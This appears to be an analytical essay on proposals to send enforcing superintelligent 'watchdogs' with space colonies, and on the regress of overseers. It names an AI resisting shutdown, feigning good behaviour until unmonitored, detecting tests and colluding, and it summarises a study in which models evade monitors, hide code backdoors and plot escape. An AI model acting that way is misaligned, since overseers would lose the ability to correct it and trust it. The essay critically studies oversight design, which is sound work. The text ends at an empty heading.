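# Who guards the guardians when each space colony has its own watchdog

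## The proposal to send an enforcing AI with every colony

In writing on the far future, a watchdog, which some authors call a nightwatchman, is a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that would travel with settlers to another star. It would stop anyone there from committing a short list of catastrophic acts, and otherwise leave the colony (the settled star system) to govern itself. The fullest account of the idea is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

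The proposal would give each star system a guard strong enough to stop anyone in the colony, and therefore too strong for the colonists to stop. If the watchdog has a defect, a faction gains control of it, or its goals turn out to be bad, the colonists cannot remove it, and the nearest outside help is years away.

### Why colonies might need a guard

The proposal responds to the worry that an act in one colony could destroy or ruin many others. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) discusses ten possible catastrophes of this kind, from self-replicating war machines to collisions with other universes. The clearest case is vacuum decay. According to this hypothesis, empty space is only metastable, and a great enough concentration of energy could tip a small region of it into a more stable state. That region would grow as a bubble at the speed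 of light, so no warning could arrive before it, and it would tear apart all the matter it reached.

Nobody knows whether anyone could start such a bubble. Stone used a survey to put the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. Lukas Finnveden objected that the survey figure was for decay being possible in principle, and that respondents thought it significantly less likely that anyone could induce it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can induce anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden gave the counterexample of a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms. Physicists can work out how it would behave, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. Finnveden's argument is stronger. Forethought relies on an estimate by Damon Binder, who puts the chance that deliberate triggering is possible at about 25%, even at the limits of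 technology. A 25% chance is ample reason for a precaution when the loss would be total, but it also means that the danger behind the most dramatic argument for watchdogs probably does not exist.

Spreading out across planets is a good defence against most disasters, since an asteroid that hits one planet misses the rest, but it does nothing against vacuum collapse. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which the philosopher Toby Ord classes vacuum collapse among the risks that are "almost completely correlated" across planets. In a comment on Stone's post, Ord added that settlement makes this kind of risk worse, because each new colony is another place the accident could begin, and a tiny chance per colony adds up over billions of them.

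Governments on Earth mostly deal with wrongdoing by punishing it afterwards, which would not work between stars. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of the voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Between galaxies the delay reaches millions of years, and Forethought doubts that anyone would respond to an aggressor that conquered an occupied galaxy, because each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences than commit the large resources an expedition would need. A vacuum collapse would leave nobody alive to punish whoever caused it. An enforcer would therefore have to be present already and act before the wrongdoing occurred.

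Forethought also assumes that space may be defence-dominant, which means that holding a star system is much easier than conquering it. One argument for this, from Finnveden, is that a long-range attacker must concentrate a great deal of energy on a very small target, which the defender can move unpredictably to spoil the aim. In the 2025 post, Stone expected offence to win once technology matures, but has since come to think that fundamental physics favours the defender. If Forethought is right, colonies have little to fear from invasion, but outsiders would find it just as hard to intervene in a colony that inflicts suffering on an enormous scale, or in one whose watchdog has gone bad.

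### From the singleton to a guard on every ship

The idea of the watchdog comes from the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom gave a reason why people might want one. Research may eventually produce a technology that makes it easy to devastate civilisation, and the world would then need far stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now. As an example, he described a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear so that the authorities could intervene before an attack.

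On Earth one agency can reach any place within hours. Across interstellar distances it cannot, so it would have to be present in every system from the start, as many enforcers with a single set of rules. Stone arrived at much the same point by asking what a governance system would need in order to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes, and set six requirements:

1. It spreads ahead of human civilisation, or at least along with it, through every region that civilisation can affect.
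2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every potential route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that bears on those routes.
5. It has, or can call on, the power to stop any actor from bringing either about.
6. It can identify emerging alien civilisations and either work with them or build itself into them, so that the other conditions continue to hold.

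Stone said that complete knowledge of the dangers, sight of every relevant act and the power to intervene "basically describe God". People might have to create a superintelligence before they settled other stars. Stone admitted that the arrangement has "very authoritarian vibes" and hoped that a long period of reflection would settle the questions about freedom. But the requirement that nobody can overthrow the system leaves its subjects without a remedy, and none of the six requirements limits what the system itself may do. Stone also raised the option of a back door. Under its own rules, the system would let someone cause a galaxy-ending catastrophe if it failed to prevent astronomical suffering, on the ground that some fates are worse than destruction.

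Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, raised the idea almost in passing on 27 June 2025, when he rejected Stone's title in a single sentence. He wrote that people would probably find some way to enforce laws, for example by "having AI monitors travel with people and force them not to do stuff". Finnveden took up the suggestion two days later and added that interstellar settlement is so hard and slow that very capable AIs will probably exist first, with plenty of time to find good solutions. Aviel Parrack was more torn in a long comment that August. Parrack had opposed strong space governance for years out of fear of tyranny, and still asked what would happen if the government became corrupt or inept and nobody could overthrow it. Parrack's tentative answer was enforcement by "servant angels who are powerful but have low privilege".

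Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a version for Earth, using an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, preserves its own monopoly on force, and does nothing more. Neyman's AI would stop invasions and large bioterror attacks, block or audit rival superintelligences, and resist any attempt to shut it down outside procedures fixed in advance. It would also hold back premature claims to space, so a country that had obtained a large share of the reachable universe through bargaining could not send probes to occupy it. Neyman learned afterwards that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea, under nearly the same name, in 2022. Neyman intended the arrangement as a transition that a consensus of major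 powers, all on the same planet as the AI, could amend or end.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends how governments should handle superintelligence. One sentence in a supplement to it extended the nightwatchman idea to space, suggesting that a watchdog aboard each probe could prevent the new colony from seizing resources that belonged to others. About seven weeks later, Forethought developed that suggestion into a design.

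### How Forethought's design would work

Under the proposal, no probe could leave the solar system without a watchdog aboard. Departures might have to wait until people had decided how to build the watchdog and what to include in the universal code, the list of prohibitions that all watchdogs enforce. Forethought's code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. Waiting would also help because the closer technology is to its limits at departure, the better the designers know which dangers the watchdog must look for.

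Forethought concedes that a rule covering every probe is stricter than necessary, since a very slow craft, or one without self-replicating equipment, threatens nobody. But it insists that the watchdog cannot be sent later, because a colony with a head start might outrun or overpower it. Stone was less worried about early missions, arguing that a ship launched in the next couple of decades would be so slow that a faster one could overtake it and invite the settlers to join the system of governance. These views are compatible for primitive ships. The disagreement is over how advanced the technology must be to become dangerous, which Forethought says nobody yet knows.

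Once it arrives, the watchdog would maintain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to overcome any opposition within the colony. This should be easy at first, when the probe's machinery is the only industry in the system, but it gets harder as the colony grows. The watchdog might then have to control which rivals can emerge, by monitoring industrial build-up and the creation of new superintelligences and making sure that each new one either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it.

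To enforce the code, the watchdog or a delegate it trusts would audit how colonists use computing power and other resources. It would need to detect work on superweapons, preparations for launches to other stars, and attempts to blind or disarm it, which could mean watching every large industrial facility in the system. Forethought likens these audits to Bostrom's freedom tags, but hopes it will be enough to watch heavy industry and leave individuals alone. Surveillance could also be lighter where the stakes are lower. A few people dodging a galactic tax would do little harm, but surveillance to prevent vacuum decay can tolerate almost no errors.

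The scheme spreads because each watchdog controls which ships leave its colony. A ship may leave only if it carries a copy of the watchdog and obeys any rules against wasteful racing for resources. Each colony's watchdog thus installs the next colony's. As long as every watchdog does its job, no colony can be founded without one, however far the settlers go.

The watchdogs would also accept policy updates from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition after a vote, or a warning that someone has found another way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few such warnings, because scientists should have worked out most of the relevant physics before anyone leaves. Even so, anyone who could forge updates or take over the channel that carries them could redirect every watchdog that accepts them.

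Some of a watchdog's functions are optional. It could enforce contracts between people in different star systems, who would otherwise have no practical way to check that the other party was keeping a promise. It might also collect taxes to fund public goods. Each extra duty gives it more to inspect and more reasons to intervene.

Forethought defends the whole package as close to the least permanent commitment that would avoid catastrophe. It is comparing the package with much more drastic alternatives: converting the universe into matter arranged for maximum pleasure, or handing every important decision in each system to a wise sovereign AI. The comparison is fair with respect to purpose but less reassuring with respect to power, because a nightwatchman with a decisive advantage could do nearly everything the sovereign could, and only its instructions prevent it from doing so.

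A reader replying to *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the EA Forum proposed raising people's resources tenfold at a time and observing the results, as practice before granting them their full share of the cosmos. After the first increase, about seven more would give each person a share of the Sun's whole output. We would learn a good deal from such trials about how people misuse new power, but less about a watchdog light-years from anyone able to correct it.

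Stone has also sketched ways to avoid far-reaching catastrophes without a watchdog in each colony. One is to cap each civilisation's resources below the level needed to cause such a catastrophe. Another is to send out only uninhabited outposts, which would gather energy or do other useful work, so that no independent actors are out there to cause one.

### How a watchdog can go wrong

A watchdog can be flawed from the start because of a bug, a gap in the code or a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. A sound watchdog can later be captured by a faction and serve it instead of its mandate. A watchdog can also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. No one in the colony is better placed to do so, because the watchdog must understand every route to disaster in order to block them all, and it has the power to take any of them.

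A watchdog can fail silently or actively, and the difference matters a great deal to the other colonies. It fails silently if it stops preventing catastrophes but causes none, for example when its sensors miss a secret vacuum-decay experiment. It fails actively if it uses its power to commit, permit or impose a grave harm, for example when it finds the experiment and then holds off the colonists who are trying to shut the experiment down.

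A silent failure does damage only if somebody in the colony then attempts something terrible, which may not happen for a very long time. But it is hard to notice, because a peaceful colony looks the same whether or not its watchdog is working. An active failure does damage by itself, and the colonists cannot resist it. The damage may still be limited to one system if the watchdog enslaves its own colony and does nothing more, whereas a silent failure in the wrong colony could destroy every system.

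Forethought calls the scheme "a single point of vulnerability", a concern that covers both active and silent failure. If all the watchdogs were identical and shared a bug, they could fail actively, with a decisive advantage over every settled system at once. Forethought suggests building them in very different ways to reduce this risk. But using more designs raises the chance that at least one is defective and fails silently, letting its star system go rogue. Many other precautions have the same drawback. For example, a watchdog that colonists can easily switch off is less able to tyrannise them, but it is also less able to stop a group of colonists who want it off for malicious reasons.

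## Why adding another overseer does not end the problem

Colonists who worry about their watchdog could install a second AI to watch it. The second AI would help only if it could stop the watchdog. Since the watchdog can already overcome everyone else in the colony, an AI able to stop it would be the strongest power in the star system. The colonists would then have the same worry about the second AI, and adding a third would repeat the problem.

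This is the regress of oversight, and it needs just two premises:

1. Any agent powerful enough to do grave harm needs a guard who can stop it.
2. Any guard who can stop such an agent is powerful enough to do grave harm.

Together the premises imply that every guard needs another guard, so there is no last one. But a colony has only a finite number of guards. If it has five, and each answers to another of the five, following the line of oversight upwards leads back to the same guard within five steps. In practice, either somebody goes unguarded or the guards form a circle. A more hopeful reply denies the second premise. Perhaps many weak parties can together restrain a strong one, if each gains by enforcing the rules on everyone else.

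### Juvenal's guards and Plato's

The problem is usually known by a phrase from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" Juvenal was writing about adultery. In a long tirade against Roman wives, old friends advise a husband to lock his wife indoors under guard, and the poet replies that she will begin with the guards. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a manuscript with a longer version of the passage, in which the guards keep quiet about her affairs because she sleeps with them too. Scholars still argue over whether Juvenal wrote the extra lines, and modern editors regard even the three familiar lines as a later insertion.

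In Juvenal's satire, the wife corrupts the guards who are supposed to restrain her. This is a case of capture, not an attempt by the guards to rule the household. Another guard would not stop her if she could corrupt that one too.

Plato gives the opposite view in *Republic*, though almost as an aside. Socrates has just ruled that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The rest of the dialogue gives some basis for this confidence. Socrates proposes to educate the guardians carefully, watch them from childhood, and let them guard the city only if they pass tests in which they are likely to be deceived or to forget their duty.

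In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted a pessimistic view of the problem with an optimistic one. He argued that Juvenal's question leads to a regress, with each guardian needing another, and remarked that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Even if each guardian can watch several others, the capacity for guarding runs out. Yet Hurwicz also observed that societies enforce many of their rules reasonably well, so something must stop the regress.

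### What a longer chain of command does

Suppose that each tier of a hierarchy has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and that the top tier can command all the others and correct any that misbehave. The hierarchy then does harm only if the top tier is corrupt. The lower tiers may notice that an order is monstrous, but they cannot refuse it, so the chance of harm is 1% whether there are two tiers or fifty.

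Placing a new overseer above the old one therefore changes only which machine the 1% chance of corruption applies to. The colony gains if the new overseer is more trustworthy, since a top overseer with a 0.1% chance of corruption would lower the whole risk to 0.1%. But then the colony could have made that machine its watchdog in the first place.

Other arrangements of the same tiers give very different results, if each tier's corruption is independent of the others':

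| Number of tiers | The top commands the rest | Any corrupt tier can do the harm alone | The harm requires every tier to be corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Adding overseers increases the risk if each can do harm alone, for instance because each controls its own weapons. The risk is much lower if each can veto the others, which is why dividing a watchdog's powers is attractive. However, the figure of 1 in 10²⁰ is not credible, because it assumes that ten AIs, probably built by the same engineers, would have entirely unrelated faults.

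### A guard that needs no guarding

The simplest way to stop the regress is to put somebody trustworthy at the top. Hurwicz called such people "intervenors". Their ethical standards rule out corruption, and they have enough power, money, charisma or public respect to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. Hurwicz thought that intervenors are rare but exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. On this reading, Glaucon was assuming that all the city's guardians were intervenors.

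Some enforcement needs no guardian. Hurwicz mentioned the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and a custom among some tribes in Washington state of leaving an offender without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim back. Nobody can bribe the spikes, but they can enforce only a rule simple enough to build into them, and whoever installs them decides where they go. The nearest equivalent for a watchdog would be a mathematical proof that it cannot act outside its mandate.

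Eric Neyman's proposal for a watchdog on Earth, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, relies on an intervenor. It assumes that people have "basically figured out" how to train AIs that they trust to be aligned, meaning that the AIs reliably have the goals their makers intended. If that assumption holds, the regress of overseers needing overseers never begins. But the rest of the design would help little if the assumption is wrong, because nobody could overpower the AI.

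It would be hard to know whether a particular AI was an intervenor. We assess human judges partly on a long record of decisions, made with real power and watched by people who could have removed them for bad ones. A watchdog has no comparable record when it leaves the solar system. Its makers have seen it behave well only while they could still switch it off, and an AI that intended to misbehave later would also have had good reason to behave well then.

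### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz also described a finite arrangement with nobody at the top. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz said the circle succeeds if "watching" means successfully producing truthful behaviour. That condition assumes most of what we wanted to know, which is whether watching makes guards truthful. The three guards could also agree to split the treasure and not report one another.

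In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021), the economist Bruno Strulovici similarly objects that each guard in the circle indirectly controls its own guard. Strulovici then asks whether a long chain of monitors, in which no monitor answers to its own target, would do better.

In Strulovici's model, someone decides whether to commit a crime. A first monitor can pay to investigate, but an investigation uncovers a crime only some of the time. The monitor can then accuse the suspect, truthfully or not. A second monitor checks whether the accusation was honest, a third checks the second, and so on. The monitors care only about money, and one who finds evidence against the previous monitor can take money to stay silent instead of reporting it.

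Suppose the fine for a false accusation is 10. A guilty monitor would pay up to 10 for silence, so the reward for exposing the lie must be at least 10. But the next monitor could then try to collect that reward by making an accusation without investigating. Only the threat of a fine can deter this, and because investigators catch liars only some of the time, the fine must be larger than 10. The next monitor, if guilty, would pay a larger bribe to avoid this larger fine, so the reward for exposing that monitor must be larger too.

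Strulovici proves that monitoring can stay honest only if the rewards along the chain have no upper limit, because under any ceiling, honest monitoring would eventually require rewards above it. Any real society can pay only so much, so honest investigation must fail somewhere along the chain. The monitor just before that point has no honest successor to fear and so stops investigating honestly too, as does each earlier monitor, back to the first. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians when rewards are limited and neighbours are corruptible.

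The theorem applies to monitors with no ethical motives, and Strulovici takes it as evidence of how much institutions depend on people who have some. So adding overseers does not remove the need for trustworthy ones. For AIs, the model may understate the risk of collusion, since it assumes that monitors want different things and have to bargain. Two copies of a watchdog with the same bad goal could cooperate without bribes. Watchdogs in different star systems might find it harder to collude, but they would also find it harder to monitor each other.

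### Rules that everyone gains by enforcing

Hurwicz's more interesting examples do not require anyone to be virtuous. Suppose the police and the officials who supervise them are corrupt. If the supervisors are elected, voters who suffer from the corruption can vote them out, which gives the next supervisors a selfish reason to keep the police honest. The oversight is circular, because the police also guard the voters. In another case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. They were not elected, but the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

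Economists would describe such a stable arrangement as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Some economists call these equilibria self-enforcing. Hurwicz disagreed, because the usual analysis considers only the moves that the rules allow, and real people can also cheat. He distinguished the game that the lawmakers intended from the "true game", which also includes every illegal move a player could make. He counted a rule as successfully enforced only if, in the true game, breaking it is less attractive than following it. Prohibition in the United States was his example of a rule that never passed this test.

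The economist Kaushik Basu, in *The republic of beliefs*, extends this reasoning to the law as a whole. Passing a law does not change what anybody is physically able to do. Basu argues that people obey it because it acts as a focal point, letting them coordinate on one of several self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. He models politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested players like everyone else, whereas older economic models of law tended to assume that enforcers automatically carry out whatever the statute requires.

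A traffic officer who stops a speeding minister might write a ticket because the officer expects trouble from a superior for letting the minister go. The superior expects trouble from a court or a newspaper, and the judge and the editor have expectations of their own. None of them needs to be stronger than all the others. If everyone expected ministers to get away with speeding, the same officer would let the minister go, even though the law had not changed.

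Among humans, the regress of overseers can end with the people who carry out orders, because a human ruler has hardly any strength of their own. A governor of a thousand colonists who is personally as strong as one of them rules only as long as others carry out orders. If most of the colonists expect one another to refuse an unlawful order, each can refuse safely and the order is not carried out.

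If the governor is replaced by a watchdog as strong as ten thousand colonists, which runs its own factories and weapons, its orders go through even if all thousand colonists refuse at once. Each colonist can foresee this, so none has a reason to risk refusing. The equilibrium fails against a watchdog with the decisive advantage that Forethought proposes, because the colonists' beliefs no longer determine what the watchdog can do.

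Elections do not help by themselves. Hurwicz assumed that voting is free and that a defeated official actually leaves. In the true game, a watchdog can also ignore the result. If it obeys the vote anyway, it does so because of its goals, so the colony is still relying on an intervenor. This does not settle which of the inhabitants' decisions a well-behaved watchdog should obey.

A reader's comment on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* raises a related problem with negotiating an end to such an arrangement. War is the last resort in today's geopolitics, and every bargain reflects what the parties would get if talks failed. An AI that bans war has to replace it with another last resort, and its choice will shape every later deal, including any deal to retire the AI.

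An equilibrium could survive if several AIs were close enough in strength to need one another's cooperation. But the colony would then be giving up the decisive advantage that was supposed to let its watchdog stop anyone.

### Catching a lazy monitor with staged violations

Many guards fail through laziness. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposes a contract to address this. It makes monitors responsible for the quality of their own monitoring, even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what they saw.

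A working paper with the same title, by Rahman (2010), begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he will report none without counting. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till herself on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he does not.

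Suppose Ann pays Bob 100 for each correct report, counting takes effort that he values at 10, and Ann tests him by taking money on one night in five. If Bob counts, he is always right and nets 90. If he skips the count and always reports that all is well, he is right four nights in five and earns 80 on average, so he counts. But if Ann took money on only one night in twenty, he would earn 95 on average without counting, and he would stop. She would have to double his wage just to make counting worth as much to him as not counting. The wage needed to keep him counting rises as the tests become rarer.

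Rahman's formal version has a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. Robinson doesn't see the instruction, and the owner pays him only if his report matches it. If one instruction in ten is to shirk, Robinson receives about 1.11 for correctly reporting work and 10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he checks on Friday every time, he expects 2 in pay. If he never checks and always reports work, he expects 1 in pay and saves effort worth 1, so he does equally well either way, and slightly higher pay would make checking the better choice. The owner can make staged shirking as rare as desired, but the payment for correctly reporting it then grows without limit.

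Governments already use tests like this. Airport authorities superimpose images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. American investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near their own officers to see who would turn the wallets in.

The method avoids the regress because the tester already knows the right answer, so nobody has to watch the monitor. Rahman also addresses the worry that a monitor might cheat more subtly. If the cheating changes the pattern of reports, the owner can detect it and withhold payment. If the pattern is the same as under honest monitoring, whatever the workers do, the monitor is still catching shirkers and the cheating does no damage. The monitor might then deviate again from this new behaviour, but because it has a finite number of possible actions, the deviations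 must end at a behaviour that still catches shirkers.

This leaves the question of who monitors the owner. In a version with two workers, Rahman arranges the payments so that they always cancel out among Robinson and the workers. The owner neither gains nor loses from any report, and so has no motive to lie. Collusion is a more serious weakness, as Rahman acknowledges, because Friday can tell Robinson what his instructions were. Strulovici adds that the owner and the worker could also make a corrupt bargain.

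The scheme works only if the monitor cannot tell a test from a real theft. Suppose Bob learns to recognise nine out of ten of Ann's thefts without counting, perhaps because she leaves the drawer slightly open. He can report a mismatch on those nights, report nothing on the others, and earn 98 for no work. If he recognises every test, he earns the full 100. Worse, he now has a reason to conceal real thefts. If a waiter empties the till and Bob knows it wasn't Ann, reporting the mismatch would cost him his wage.

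A watchdog would be very good at spotting tests. The colonists might stage a fake vacuum-decay experiment to see whether the watchdog intervened, but they would have to plan and build the fake inside a star system it monitors. Even current AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

Even if the watchdog could not tell tests from real events, two problems would remain. A watchdog that planned to seize the colony next year could pass every test of its vigilance this year, so the tests are better at detecting a watchdog that fails to act than one that acts against the colony. The colonists also have no equivalent of Ann's power to withhold Bob's wage, because the watchdog can take what it wants.

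### Weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones

So far we have assumed that a guard must be at least as strong as what it guards. AI researchers hope to avoid this requirement with scalable oversight, in which a weaker but trusted AI supervises a stronger one. In the nested version, the stronger AI becomes trusted once it passes its supervisor's checks, then supervises a still stronger one, and so on up to superintelligence. For a watchdog, this would have to happen before launch. If it succeeded, it would produce the trustworthy guard that the other solutions rely on.

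In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how likely oversight is to succeed. They treated it as a game between a Guard and a "Houdini", an AI trying to evade oversight, and had many language models play each role against one another. They rated the players on the chess Elo scale, on which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. Each model had separate ratings for its skill as Guard and as Houdini, and a rating for general ability taken from a public leaderboard. The researchers could then estimate how much a gain in general ability improves play in each role.

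They used four games, and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 points above the first Guard's, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What happens | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one | 51.7% |
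| Backdoor Code | One AI hides a flaw in a working program and another inspects the code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI at a fictional company plots to escape while a monitor tries to prevent it | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

The games differed in which side benefited more from greater general ability. In Mafia, it improved detection more than deception. In Debate and Wargames, it helped the overseers and did almost nothing for their opponents. The attackers gained more only in Backdoor Code, where smarter models were more likely to write a working flaw but no better at hiding it. This is the most encouraging part of the study for anyone designing oversight, because it suggests looking for tasks in which checking improves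 with ability faster than cheating does.

Extra overseers can help considerably, but only in a game that already favours the overseer, and only up to a point. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities together. In one invented case, the final AI is 800 points above the first Guard, but the game favours Guards by 400 points between players of equal general ability. On their formula, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps of 400 points 25%, and four steps of 200 points 33%. With eight steps the figure falls to 27%, because each step is easier but more of them can fail. If the game gives Guards no such advantage, splitting the task lowers the chance of success. A 400-point gap, for example, gives 9% in one step and 6% in two.

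These success rates are poor guides to a real watchdog. The models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's. The researchers told them to be deceptive, which is different from an AI having deceptive goals of its own. Role-playing an escape is also much easier than escaping. In Debate, the two debaters might also collude against the judge. The calculation for several steps treats each step as independent, although in a real chain one mistake could affect the next. If a corrupt AI passes its inspection, it becomes the trusted inspector of its successor, and the honest AIs further down can no longer do much about it.

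Engels and colleagues also consider a case where people must repeat the whole process at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. Each repetition then reduces the chance that people are still in control by the same proportion. If the process fails 1% of the time, that chance falls to about half after 69 repetitions.

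## How reliable a watchdog must be

A watchdog makes other colonies safer only if it prevents more far-reaching catastrophes (acts in one colony that destroy or ruin many others) than it causes. Let c be the chance per century that a colony without a watchdog would cause such a catastrophe, and m the share of these that a watchdog would fail to stop. Let w be the chance per century that the watchdog causes one itself. The risk from the colony is c without the watchdog and cm + w with it, so the watchdog helps only if

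w < c(1 − m).

Suppose that c is 1 in a million, m is 1 in 1,000 and w is 1 in 10 million. This watchdog easily meets the condition and cuts the colony's risk about tenfold. The table compares it with some alternatives, assuming 100 million colonies:

| Type of watchdog | Share missed (m) | Chance that it causes a catastrophe (w) | Catastrophes expected per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100 |
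| The one just described | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10.1 |
| Far more vigilant | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 10.0 |
| Careless but safer | 1 in 10 | 1 in a billion | 10.1 |
| Perfectly vigilant but dangerous | 0 | 1 in 500,000 | 200 |

Making the watchdog a thousand times more vigilant barely reduces the risk, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the watchdog itself. A watchdog that misses a tenth of all attempts does just as well if it is a hundred times less likely to cause a catastrophe itself.

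Ten catastrophes a century is still far too many if one can destroy everything. On average, the watchdogs would only delay the first from about one year to about ten.

The condition also leaves out some of the harm, since a watchdog that enslaves its own colony and does nothing else adds nothing to w. And c may change once a watchdog arrives, because colonists who expect it to stop any disaster may take more risks.

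### A target for every colony and all time

Forethought wants watchdogs that enforce the universal code with "100% reliability". In a note, it relaxes this to reliability high enough to keep the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, far below one.

If 100 million colonies last for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the watchdogs must guard 10¹⁵ colony-centuries (a colony-century is one colony for one century). To keep the expected number of failures down to 0.01, the failure rate must be 10⁻¹⁷ per colony per century, ten billion times lower than the 1 in 10 million in the example. If colonists would otherwise cause catastrophes at a rate of 1 in a million per colony per century, a watchdog that never caused one itself could still miss at most one attempt in 100 billion.

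These assumptions are modest compared with the proposal's. Forethought describes billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. That is at least 10¹⁵ systems, which lowers the permitted rate to 10⁻²⁴. The expansion of the universe will eventually help by carrying galaxies out of one another's reach, but a reader of Stone's post pointed out that our own group of galaxies will not be isolated this way for another 100 to 150 billion years.

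Toby Ord made a similar calculation in a comment on the same post. He thought that reducing humanity's risk to 1% per century might not be very hard. But with 100 billion settled systems, each system's share of that 1% would be 0.00000000001%, and he was much less sure that anyone could achieve this.

### Why testing cannot show that a watchdog is good enough

If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This falls to 5% when np is about 3. Testers therefore need about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p.

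To show a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁷, testers would need 3 × 10¹⁷ colony-centuries, which is 300 times the future that the watchdogs are meant to protect. Assuming a smaller future would permit a higher failure rate and so a shorter test, but the test would still be 300 times as long as that future. Even the break-even condition is impractical to test. To show that w is below 1 in a million, testers would have to run a thousand colonies for 300,000 years without a failure.

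Aircraft designers face a milder version of this problem, which Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, analysed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. A watchdog that met the target of 10⁻¹⁷ would have an hourly failure rate about nine trillion times lower than this system's.

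Fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

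Faster testing works for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the first failure in about 16 months. The designers of a watchdog could similarly save time by simulating only crises. They would then have to know which crises to simulate and how often each would arise, and they might leave out a new way of destroying the universe.

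Another approach is to have several separately written programs vote on each decision. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, two of them will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared flaw makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it. Ruling out such joint failures by testing would therefore again take impossibly long.

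Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest claims about reliability. A watchdog might still be reliable enough, even though testing could not show it. Ord notes that the objective probability of disaster has to be tiny, but people do not need to be 99.999999999% sure that it is. An argument about how the watchdog works, such as a mathematical proof, might justify a claim that no amount of testing could.

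A reader of Forethought's article proposed raising people's resources tenfold at a time. The best argument for this is that trials can still reveal common faults. Suppose that 10,000 communities went through eight such stages, each lasting a century, without a catastrophe. This would show only that the rate of catastrophes was below about 1 in 27,000 per community per century. A fault that caused a catastrophe once in a thousand community-centuries would almost certainly have appeared, but one that did so once in a million probably would not.

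Each stage would also give people new abilities, but even in the last stage they could use no more energy than the Sun puts out. In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder judges it very unlikely that anyone could trigger vacuum decay in the near term with the resources of the solar system. The trials would therefore probably end before anyone had that ability, which is the most dangerous of all.

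### The safest number of planets

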